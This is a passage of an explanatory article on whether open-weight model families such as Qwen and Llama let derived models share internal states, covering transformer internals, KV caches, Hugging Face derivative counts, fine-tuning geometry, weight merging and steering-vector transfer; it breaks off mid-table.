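# Open-weight model families as shared internal formats between AI developers

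## Internal states, model families and the idea of a shared format

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a current model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect its inner workings and train it further. Many companies and research groups continue training a published model for their own purposes instead of building one from scratch, then release the result under a new name. They very often start with a model from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba or the Llama family of Meta.

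Two products with this history can look unrelated from outside, although both began as the same file. Because of this shared origin, one might be able to use the intermediate results of the other's computation unchanged, though nobody planned for this. Similarly, two word processors can open the same document if both store documents in the same way. The easiest way to see what these intermediate results are is to follow a few words through a model.

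### From a phrase to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Researchers introduced this design in 2017 for translation, according to *How do Transformers work?* by Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public site for sharing models. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool that runs GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in a web browser.

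The tokenizer, a small program that runs before the model, first cuts the phrase into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. Here it produces four: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries, and the lists of GPT-4-class models have roughly 100,000, according to teaching slides from LUMS (2026), a university in Lahore. The cuts often ignore spelling and grammar. In the slides, "strawberry" becomes "straw" and "berry", so the model receives two tokens instead of ten letters. Another tokenizer may cut the same text in different places and produce a different number of tokens.

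Each token on the list has its own vector, a row of numbers called its embedding. The row has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 or more in many larger models. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The model does the rest of its computation on the resulting four rows of numbers, not on letters.

These rows pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 80 in Llama-3-70B. All layers have the same structure, but each has its own weights. Within a layer, an attention step first mixes information between positions, and a small network then transforms each row separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the row that layer outputs for it, so "powers" has one hidden state per layer. Cho and colleagues note that earlier layers tend to capture low-level features and later ones more abstract meaning.

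The attention step matters most for what follows. In every layer the model multiplies the incoming hidden state $h$ of each token by three weight matrices, and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026), the key is $k = W_K h$ and the value is $v = W_V h$; the query has a matrix of its own in the same way. The model then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, itself included, and uses the result to blend the values:

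$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $o_t$ is the output for token $t$, $d_h$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the raw comparisons into positive shares that add up to one. If a layer is combining " em" and "powers" back into "empowers", the share $\alpha$ that links "powers" to " em" will be large. Each layer has several attention heads, which run these comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices. A mask blocks every comparison with a later token.

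After the last layer, the model uses only the final hidden state of the last token, "powers". It multiplies this row by one more matrix, which gives a score for each of the 50,257 tokens on the list, and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks one token, for example " users". The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

### What survives each step

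Recomputing everything from the first token at each step would waste a lot of work. Because of the mask, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of "Data", so the software stores them in the KV cache. Past queries don't need to be stored. As the formula shows, and as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, the output at step $t$ requires only the newest query, but the keys and values of every token up to that point.

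Running a model has two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, it produces one token at a time. For each new token, it computes a key and value, appends them to the cache, and compares the token's query with all the keys in the cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes both phases more fully.

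Ordinary software discards nearly everything else, including the old queries, each layer's hidden states once the next layer has used them, and the probabilities once a token has been sampled. If " users" is chosen with a probability of 40 per cent over " people" with 35, the text doesn't show how close the choice was.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods by which models exchange internal states, points out that one token can convey at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 15 to 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. The gap is real, but the second figure measures storage space, and nobody supposes that the model fills that space with useful content. Liu also acknowledges that a message of many tokens conveys more than one token does.

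A second reason for caution is that any copy of the same model given the same full text will rebuild the same cache, apart from small rounding differences. The cache therefore adds no information beyond the text and the weights, and only saves computation. Information is lost when a model processes a long document and passes on only a short written summary, since the recipient cannot rebuild the document's cache from the summary.

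The cache takes far more space than the text it represents. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a figure of 0.33 MB per token for Llama-3-70B, so a thousand tokens, which take a few kilobytes as plain text, occupy about 330 MB. The cache can be larger or smaller than the hidden states, depending on how many query heads share one set of keys and values. If that number is $g$ and a layer's hidden state has $d$ numbers per token, the layer's part of the cache has $2d/g$. Llama-3-70B has $g = 8$, so its cache is a quarter of the size of its hidden states. In GPT-2 every head has its own keys and values, so the cache is twice as large as the hidden states. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Speedup* that a program generating text has to hold the cache anyway, whereas saving all the hidden states takes extra memory. This is a good part of why attempts to hand over internal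 states so often hand over the cache.

A customer who uses a model through a chat window can't see any of this, but someone who has the weights can access all of it. In Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the simplest way to load a model gives a "barebones" version that outputs hidden states but no text, and a developer adds another component to get text.

### How one model descends from another

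The word "model" can refer to either an architecture or a checkpoint. An architecture is the layout of a network, including the number of layers, the width of the rows and the number of heads. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights for an architecture. Hugging Face's standard example is BERT, an older Google architecture, and bert-base-cased, one of its checkpoints. Two checkpoints can have the same architecture but entirely different weights.

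In pretraining, the developer sets a model's weights to random numbers and trains it on a very large body of text, which can take weeks and a great deal of money. The result, called a base model, is the first useful checkpoint. A family name such as Llama covers several base models. For example, Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B separately, so they share a brand and a recipe but not weights.

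Developers have five common ways to make a new model using an existing one, and these methods differ in what the new model takes from the existing one.

| Method | What the developer does | Weights that the new model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues to train a copy of the model, usually briefly and on narrower data | All of them, as the starting point |
| Adapter (LoRA) | Freezes the model and trains a small set of extra weights on top | All of them, unchanged |
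| Quantization | Rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits | All of them, less precisely |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging | A blend from every parent |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" | None from the teacher |

A derivative here is a model produced by any of the first four methods. Distillation is the only method that copies no weights. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, and the two may have quite different architectures.

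An adapter file looks like a model but contains only an adjustment to one. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 (about 16.8 million numbers), a LoRA adapter might hold two matrices of 4,096 by 16 (about 131,000 numbers in total), whose product the software adds to the original matrix. The adapter is useless without its base model, so *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a piece of course material, asks anyone who publishes an adapter to name the exact base model and revision. A developer can also add the product permanently and publish the result as one complete model, whose file no longer shows that an adapter was used.

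In practice the categories overlap, and names can mislead. Xing and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made by training a Qwen checkpoint on text that its own model R1 had generated. The model was meant to acquire R1's behaviour by distillation, but its weights descend from Qwen by fine-tuning. For questions about internal states, the weights matter because the numbers in a cache have a meaning only relative to the matrices that produced them and will use them.

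Chains of parents and children form a lineage, which leads back to one base model, or to several if someone merged models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped such family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants across five generations when they took their snapshot. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

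Trees like this depend on what uploaders declare. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader can name a parent in a field of the model's description, and the site then classifies the relation as fine-tune, adapter, quantized or merge. It has no class for distillation, and uploaders are not required to fill in the field.

### Formats with and without a specification

For years, people who e-mailed documents mostly sent Microsoft Word's .doc files, a format that no standards body had drawn up. Makers of other word processors supported it because their customers kept receiving such files, and where documentation was missing, they worked out the layout by examining the files. A format or habit that prevails through common use, without any formal decision, is a de facto standard. In practice, a .doc file was valid if Word could open it, and Microsoft could change the format with its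 next release.

By contrast, a committee wrote the specification for OpenDocument, the format of .odt files, and the standards consortium OASIS published it in 2005. Later editions have version numbers. The specification defines what a file must contain to conform, so a program can check whether a file conforms without relying on any particular word processor. Someone who has never seen the original software can write a compatible program from the specification alone.

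If models with a common ancestor share an internal format, it resembles .doc, except that Microsoft's engineers designed their layout and knew what each field was for, whereas nobody designed the contents of a hidden state. Developers publish a model's outer dimensions, and Hugging Face's software library stores caches in a standard arrangement, which Hugging Face's *Caching* gives as batch size, number of heads, sequence length and head dimension for each layer. But training determines what the two-hundredth number in the fourteenth layer represents, and the model's makers generally could not say what that is. Even the arrangement varies between architectures. DeepSeek-V2, for example, stores one compressed vector per token and layer and rebuilds the keys and values from it.

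Matching shapes are therefore weak evidence of compatibility. Liu warns that tensors (blocks of numbers) with the same shape "may still encode incompatible features". A word processor that misreads a file usually shows gibberish or an error message, but a model that receives a cache of the right shape from the wrong source keeps computing. The fault shows up as a worse answer, which people may not notice.

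When two models cooperate through text, the first has to generate its message token by token and the second has to process all of it again from the beginning. A shared format would let the second model use the first one's internal state, which would in principle avoid both steps and the loss of information that comes with a short summary. However, people could no longer read the message. The model that produces the state is the sender, and the model that uses it is the receiver. A translator is a trained mapping that converts the sender's states into the receiver's. Two models are directly compatible if the receiver can use the sender's states without a translator and the resulting loss of quality has been measured.

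Two running copies of one checkpoint have identical internal states by construction. A Llama model and a Qwen model come from separate pretraining runs, and Liu holds that an exchange between them needs some learned bridge. Fine-tuned versions of one base model lie in between. Liu calls their internal spaces close but not identical, and several of the methods in the survey train a translator even there. How close these spaces are determines whether a common ancestor is useful as a common format. The question is whether models that different organisations have trained further and sold under different names still share the internal format of their ancestor, and how far anyone can use it.

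## How a few base models came to underlie many developers' products

Shared ancestry can give developers a common internal format only if many of them started from the same weights. The best public evidence of how many did is the parent models that uploaders declare on Hugging Face. Several groups have counted these declarations and agree that Qwen now has more declared descendants than any other family. But their totals differ by a factor of nearly three, and a "descendant" can be anything from a commercial product to a repackaged file that nobody uses.

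### Mistral, then Llama, then Qwen

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models that the better-known developers have released since ChatGPT appeared. They left out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search. They counted a model as a derivative if its base_model tag declared a parent on their list and people had downloaded it more than five times. They excluded files in the GGUF and MLX formats, which are existing models repackaged to run on a personal computer, because popular small models attract so many of them that they would have inflated the figures for fine-tuning.

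The French company Mistral supplied the base models for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, a month after it released Llama 3.1. Qwen's share was 1 per cent in January 2024. It rose sharply after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September and reached 69 per cent in February 2026, by which time Meta's had fallen to 11 per cent.

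The 69 per cent is probably higher than Qwen's share in a normal month. Alibaba released a new generation, Qwen3.5, that February, and Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring survey that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen as holding 40 per cent or more and growing slowly from May 2025 to March 2026, while Meta and Google kept about 10 per cent each. They also attribute an earlier Qwen spike, in June 2024, mostly to spam that their filter missed.

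Models from Chinese developers were the base for 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026. Qwen accounted for 69 per cent, leaving about one per cent for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the rest, although people use their models heavily.

### Why the totals run from 113,000 to 300,000

Lambert and Brand give shares of each month's new models, while other counts total every Qwen derivative to date. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 for the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report gave 151,448, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times the total for Llama; Google was second with 82,506. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba had claimed more than 300,000 in an e-mailed statement. The newest edition of the survey, Reynolds's *State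 of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), was published on 30 November and gives a total above 170,000, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

Reported counts of Qwen derivatives differ partly because the number is growing, but more because the definitions differ. Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new derivatives a day for the first seven months of 2026, and the increase between the August and November reports fits roughly the same pace. Counting every model with a Qwen tag, rather than only those that declare a Qwen model as their parent, added almost 90,000 models in March.

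Alibaba's figure also covers more sites. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, gives a total of 300,000 derivatives, including 151,448 on Hugging Face. The other 149,000 or so would then have to be on sites such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, unless the company also used a looser definition. A model uploaded to two sites might count twice. The Next Web points out in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* that Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads was also well above the 2.045 billion that Hugging Face recorded for 2026, though Qwen comes first on either figure.

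Even 151,448 Qwen derivatives is far too high as a count of distinct products. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Alibaba's Qwen team. If the total includes these files, nearly a fifth of it consists of repackaged copies. Across all of Hugging Face, 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If the same share applies to Qwen's derivatives, about 22,000 of them have at least 200.

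A bigger problem for anyone interested in internal formats is that these totals group models by family name, and Alibaba has released more than 460 open models under the Qwen name. Derivatives of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B count toward the same total although, like Llama models of different sizes, they share no weights. Dividing 151,448 by 460 gives about 330 derivatives per released model. This average means little by itself, because the real distribution is very uneven and some of the 460 are themselves variants of others. Still, it gives a better idea of how many relatives a typical Qwen derivative has than the total does.

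### Wide trees with few generations

Laufer and colleagues treat each size as a separate base model, so in their data Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B head different family trees. Most children in the Granite tree described earlier have no children of their own, which is fairly typical. To analyze how traits pass down a family, the researchers kept only fine-tuning links and excluded merges, adapters and quantized copies, because the latter two are far less likely to have offspring. This left 191,072 parent-child pairs.

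Their counts of relatives show the shape of the trees. A parent with $n$ children produces $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of siblings, so a parent with two children produces one pair and a parent with 500 produces 124,750. The 191,072 links gave 119.8 million sibling pairs. Each pair involves two models, so the average fine-tuned model has

$$\frac{2 \times 119{,}795{,}843}{191{,}072} \approx 1{,}254$$

siblings. Such an average is possible only if a small number of parents have thousands of children each.

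The number of models falls quickly with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Each model with a grandparent is the child in exactly one such chain, so only about 21 per cent of the fine-tuned models had a parent that was itself a fine-tune. About 6 per cent had a great-grandparent. A few chains in the full data run to nearly 40 generations.

For most pairs of relatives, then, the common ancestor is one step away on each side, and each developer has had only one chance to change the weights. However, the data cover all kinds of models, and the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Trees also look shallower than they are when developers name the original base instead of the intermediate parent.

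Merges are still rare, but Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes popular enough, nearly all models on the site may end up in one connected network.

### Why developers choose the same parents

According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's August report attributed Qwen's position to steady releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use and modification with few conditions. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the agreement and its restrictions on use.

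The licence is probably the weakest of these explanations. Lambert and Brand list a permissive licence among the reasons for Llama 3's success in 2024, but Llama's licence did not become much stricter before developers moved to Qwen. Many uploaders also seem to pay little attention to licence terms. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of derived models had a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one and sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. When uploaders replaced Gemma's licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive. Companies with legal departments have more reason to care about licences, and hobbyists' uploads are not evidence of how those companies choose.

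Model size helps explain which base models developers build on. Fine-tuning a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes equipment that few developers have, whereas a model of 7 or 8 billion fits on a single good graphics card. In Lambert and Brand's data, models under 10 billion parameters account for about 75 per cent of downloads, and those of 7 to 9 billion for a third. Qwen leads among models under 10 billion, with 44 per cent of downloads. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion, with 47 per cent, which would explain why few people build on its models. Several other Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi, now publish almost nothing below 70 billion.

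In May 2026, Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four came from Alibaba, four from Meta and two from Mistral. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first with 152.4 million downloads, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was second with 133.8 million. Seven of the ten are "Instruct" versions, which their makers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. A developer who builds on one of these produces a model two steps removed from the base model, even if the new model's description mentions only the Instruct version.

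Regular releases also help keep developers in a model family. Meta released few models in the year after Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, and its share of new derivatives settled at about a tenth. The most popular family can change quickly, as it did twice between 2023 and 2025, and there are signs of strain around Qwen too. The Next Web reports that Alibaba has talked of charging the heaviest users of its open models and that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's best ones. Each change starts a new set of lineages, and internal states may not carry over from one set to the next.

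### Products with another company's weights inside

The clearest named examples are DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which the company made by further training Qwen checkpoints, as described earlier, and Llama checkpoints. By May 2026, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 24.7 million downloads, compared with 24.8 million for DeepSeek's flagship R1 and 4.6 million for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. R1 was the teacher for both distilled models, but they have no base model in common. For the purposes of a shared format, the Qwen-based model belongs with Alibaba's models and the Llama-based one with Meta's.

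The evidence is weaker for commercial products. According to the late-2025 press feature *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen*, Airbnb, Perplexity and NVIDIA all use Qwen, the Chinese carmaker BYD has built it into a dashboard assistant, and Meta is said to be using it to help develop a new model. But "using Qwen" could mean running an unmodified copy, fine-tuning one, or having Qwen write training text for a different model. Two of these companies would have closely related models only if both started from the same checkpoint.

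Much of this building goes through intermediaries. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other people's models. Many of these copies are of Qwen models, so a model that lists Unsloth as its parent may well be a Qwen derivative. The American company Thinking Machines Lab offers a training service called Tinker, where, according to Hugging Face, all the available models were open-weight. Customers who pick the same model start from the same weights, even if they are competitors, and no public count includes the derivatives they keep private.

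### American models above 100 billion parameters

The August report also said that most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published between January and July 2026 derive from Chinese ones. Newspapers repeated this claim widely. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives more detail in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. "Derive" here covers fine-tuning, quantization, conversion to another file format and adaptation to particular chips.

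That definition is generous. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in those months but no base model of its own at that scale. AMD and NVIDIA each published more than 200 new repositories, far more than anyone else, and Hugging Face regards many of these as demonstrations of their hardware. A Chinese model that AMD converts for its own processors counts as an American upload, though it is hardly an American product. The claim may well be true of repositories, and it does show how little American companies offered at this size, but it is much weaker evidence that American developers build their own large products on Chinese weights.

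Some American companies did train models from scratch. The report lists Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (952 billion parameters), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page lists more than 10 trillion tokens of published pretraining data for Nemotron. But in five of the seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

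### Usage outside the Qwen and Llama families

Derivative counts cover only the models that developers train further, and usage through hosted services looks quite different. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hosted models, gave Lambert and Brand monthly lists of the ten most used open models, measured in tokens. Meta's share of these tokens fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model made the top ten, though some people may still have been using one. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent. Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters that had been out for about a month. DeepSeek's flagships and Xiaomi's model descend from neither Qwen nor Llama, so well over half of this traffic went to models outside both families.

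OpenRouter's customers mostly pick a large model by name and use it as it is. A company that fine-tunes a small Qwen model and runs it on its own servers does not appear in that data, and it may account for only a single download on Hugging Face, however many people use its product. Lambert and Brand say that the sources they could compare show similar trends, but the sources agree much more on the overall shift towards Chinese models than on which Chinese models people use.

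Download figures are also distorted. Among models of known size, those below 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. But many of the small models do not generate text. The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Software tests that fetch a small model on every run inflate the figures further. Lambert and Brand's data exclude models that do not generate text, and small language models still dominate. Cases of many developers sharing a parent model are mainly found among these small language models.

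Other companies cannot reuse the strongest closed models in this way. Anthropic, for example, does not publish the weights of Claude Fable 5, so others cannot fine-tune and release their own versions. Open models reach scores similar to those of the best closed models two to five months later, according to 凤凰网. Zhipu and Moonshot pretrain the open models that come closest themselves, rather than deriving them from Qwen or Llama, and these models have their own internal formats. In one test of web page design, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50. On a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the tasks.

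## Why a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's internal coordinates

Two derivatives of one model can exchange internal states directly only if each number in a hidden state, such as the two-hundredth, still plays the same role in both. The positions work like map coordinates, which are useful only to someone with the same grid. Models from separate pretraining runs almost always have unrelated grids, even if they behave identically. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's grid because its training starts from the parent's weights.

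### The same function with the neurons in another order

Each position in a layer's row of numbers is a neuron. Suppose somebody swaps two neurons, along with the weights that feed them, and then swaps the matching columns in the next layer's weight matrix. The next layer still multiplies every number by its proper weight and adds up the same products, so the network's output stays the same for every input. In symbols,

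$$W_2\,\phi(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^\top)\,\phi(P W_1 x)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights before and after the neurons, $\phi$ is a simple function that each neuron applies to its own input, and $P$ is a matrix that puts the neurons in a new order. Both sides compute the same function, but the numbers in the middle come in a different order.

In a transformer, every layer adds its result to the same running hidden state. Anyone who reorders the numbers in that state must apply the same order in every layer and in the embedding and output matrices. The rearranged file then produces exactly the same text. The hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, and the number of possible orders has almost 1,900 digits.

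There are other freedoms too. In a GPT-2 attention head, somebody could multiply all queries and keys by one and the same rotation. The attention shares depend only on dot products between queries and keys, so they would not change, but the keys in the cache would be entirely different numbers. (Llama and Qwen encode a token's position inside the queries and keys, which leaves only some of these rotations available.)

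A two-neuron example shows what happens when people mix models. For some input, the parent's state is (3, 1) and its readout, the weights that turn the state into an output, is (2, −1), so its output is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. An independently trained twin has learned the same function with the two neurons swapped, so its readout is (−1, 2), and applying that readout to the parent's state gives −1. A fine-tuned child has moved only slightly away from the parent, so applying its readout to the parent's state gives an answer slightly different from 5.

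| State from | Readout from | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (3, 1) | Parent (2, −1) | 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 | 5 |
| Twin (1, 3) | Twin (−1, 2) | −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 | 5 |
| Twin (1, 3) | Parent (2, −1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 | −1 |
| Child (3.1, 0.9) | Child (2.1, −0.9) | 2.1 × 3.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 5.70 |
| Parent (3, 1) | Child (2.1, −0.9) | 2.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 | 5.40 |

The twin's output matches the parent's exactly as long as each model uses its own state. When the parent's readout receives the twin's state, it outputs −1 with no error message.

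Mixing parent and child also introduces a small error. The child's readout gives 5.40 with the parent's state, compared with 5.70 with its own. The gap of 0.30 is the child's readout multiplied by the difference between the two states, (0.1, −0.1). The mixed result is closer to the child's answer than the parent's own answer of 5 is, because part of what the child learned is in its readout, and that part still works on the parent's state.

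### Why fine-tuning does not reorder the neurons

No ordering of the neurons is better than another, so random initialization and early pretraining determine which neuron takes on which role. A second run with a different random seed assigns the roles differently.

The roles already exist when fine-tuning starts, so a child would have to undo them and rebuild them elsewhere to reach the twin's arrangement. Training doesn't push the child to do this, because a reordered network is no better at the new task. The twin is also much farther from the parent than the child is. In the example, the twin's readout is 4.24 away from the parent's, and the child's is 0.14 away.

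A standard approximation from calculus makes this more precise. Let $w$ be all the parent's weights in one long list, $d$ the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and $h(x; w)$ the hidden state for an input $x$. For a small $d$,

$$h(x;\, w + d) \approx h(x;\, w) + J d, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

$J$ is a table of derivatives taken at the parent's weights. It has one row for each number in the hidden state and one column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that number changes with that weight. The child's state is therefore the parent's state plus a displacement in the parent's coordinates. In the example, the displacement is (0.1, −0.1).

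The approximation ignores curvature, so its error grows with the square of the change. Halving $d$ halves the displacement but cuts the error to about a quarter. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) bound this error for adapters in *First-Order Steering*. They multiply an adapter by a strength $s$, where 0 leaves the parent unchanged and 1 applies the adapter in full, and treat the hidden state as a function of $s$. The error is at most $s^2/2$ times a term measuring the sharpest curvature between 0 and $s$. The displacement still depends on the input, so they average it over many prompts to get one fixed vector per adapter.

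The argument fails if the change is large or the curvature is strong, and a long retraining run can produce both. Even a small change in the weights can produce a large change in the states, because some entries of $J$ may be large. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) adds that a change in earlier layers alters the input to later layers, so one layer's weights aren't enough to calculate the displacement at that layer. Even a tiny displacement can change the answer if the receiver's readout is very sensitive in that direction, and the formula doesn't measure that sensitivity.

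*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyses the small network inside each layer of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which has three weight matrices. Two of them multiply the incoming state $h$ directly. To first order, a small change $\Delta W$ to either one adds a term $(\Delta W) h$ in the same place that a small change $\Delta h$ to the state adds $W \Delta h$. A change to the third matrix adds a term that no change to the incoming state can supply, but a correction to the layer's output can. The researchers then trained such corrections while keeping the parent's weights fixed, and on average came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

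### What fine-tuning adds to the hidden state

In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured how adapting a model to a task changes its hidden states. They adapted 18 language models from seven architecture families to 17 tasks, such as answering science questions and classifying text. For each input, they subtracted the original model's hidden state from the adapted model's, then split that difference into the average difference over all inputs and a remainder specific to that input.

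After full fine-tuning, the displacements for different inputs pointed in nearly the same direction. Their mean cosine with the average displacement was 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions), and the average accounted for 81 per cent of their total squared length. For LoRA adapters the figures were 0.91 and 83 per cent. Training on one task therefore largely shifts the internal coordinates of all inputs by the same vector. A receiver could in principle correct for most of this change by subtracting one fixed vector.

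The cosine is less impressive than it looks, though, because an untrained LoRA adapter with random weights reached 0.84 on the same tasks. The hidden states came from the last token of prompts from a single task, so they probably resembled each other already. Multiplying similar rows by one matrix gives similar results, even if the matrix is random.

Their interventions are better evidence. When they replaced each LoRA adapter's contribution with its average, which is the same for every input, the models kept 85 per cent of the gain from adaptation. They also trained a "shift adapter", which only adds one constant vector after each layer. It reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, against 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. The constant part is enough for most of the gain, but it isn't necessary for it. Models without it kept 61, 75 or 84 per cent of the gain, depending on how the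 researchers removed it.

The constant vector did worst when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher, where it kept 74 per cent of the gain. Each model also learned only one task at a time. Training on a mixture of tasks may well shift different inputs in different directions, in which case a single vector would correct less.

### Averaging and adding weights

If related models share coordinates, it should be possible to combine their weights number by number. In the example, suppose the neurons only pass on weighted sums, so that averaging the weights also averages the states. Averaging the parent and child gives a network with state (3.05, 0.95) and readout (2.05, −0.95). Its output is 5.35, midway between the parent's 5 and the child's 5.70. Averaging the parent and twin gives a network with state (2, 2) and readout (0.5, 0.5). Its output is 2, although the parent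 and twin each output 5.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues ran this kind of test on image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies further on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two results. The error did not rise along the line if they made the copies after an early phase of training, a property called linear mode connectivity. It did rise for all but the smallest networks if they made the copies at the very start.

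This suggests that the arrangement of roles becomes fixed early, long before fine-tuning a language model begins. The networks were small by current standards, so extending this to language models is an inference. Gröger and colleagues found something similar for their constant vectors. They trained several vectors for the same behaviour from different random seeds, and the weakest point on the straight line between two of them typically kept 99 per cent of the gain.

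Ilharco and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into a method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023). They subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and called the difference a task vector. Adding the vector to the base model gives it the skill, and subtracting it suppresses a behaviour. With several fine-tuned versions of one base model, a developer can add all the differences at once:

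$$w_{\text{merged}} = w_{\text{base}} + s_1 (w_1 - w_{\text{base}}) + s_2 (w_2 - w_{\text{base}}) + \dots$$

where the $s$ values set how strongly each skill counts. The sum makes sense only if each weight plays the same role in every version.

Kunda and colleagues describe three later merging methods that refine the same sum. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where two versions moved a weight in opposite directions. DARE removes a random part of the changes and scales up the rest. KnOTS first breaks the changes down into a small set of shared directions. All three address interference between skills. None needs to match neurons between models, which would be the main problem if the models came from separate pretraining runs.

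Merging shows that models' weights line up, which similar performance can't show. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark results for up to 2,934 models on Hugging Face. Taking account of which models descended from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Models clearly inherit strengths and weaknesses from their parents, but the twin in the example performs exactly like its parent and is still useless as a source of states.

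### Steering vectors between relatives

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour, for instance to make it answer more formally. The vector uses the coordinates of the model it comes from, so applying it to a related model is a fairly direct test of whether the two models' coordinates match.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained such vectors to improve models' mathematics, with one vector after each layer. This is the same construction as the shift adapter, so the experiment also tests the simplest kind of adapter. They then moved each set of vectors, without retraining, between a base model, its Instruct version and, for Qwen, the Math version. In the table, 1 means the recipient gained as much as it does from vectors trained on it, 0 means no gain, and a negative value means it got worse.

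| Vectors from | Used in | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | no Math model |
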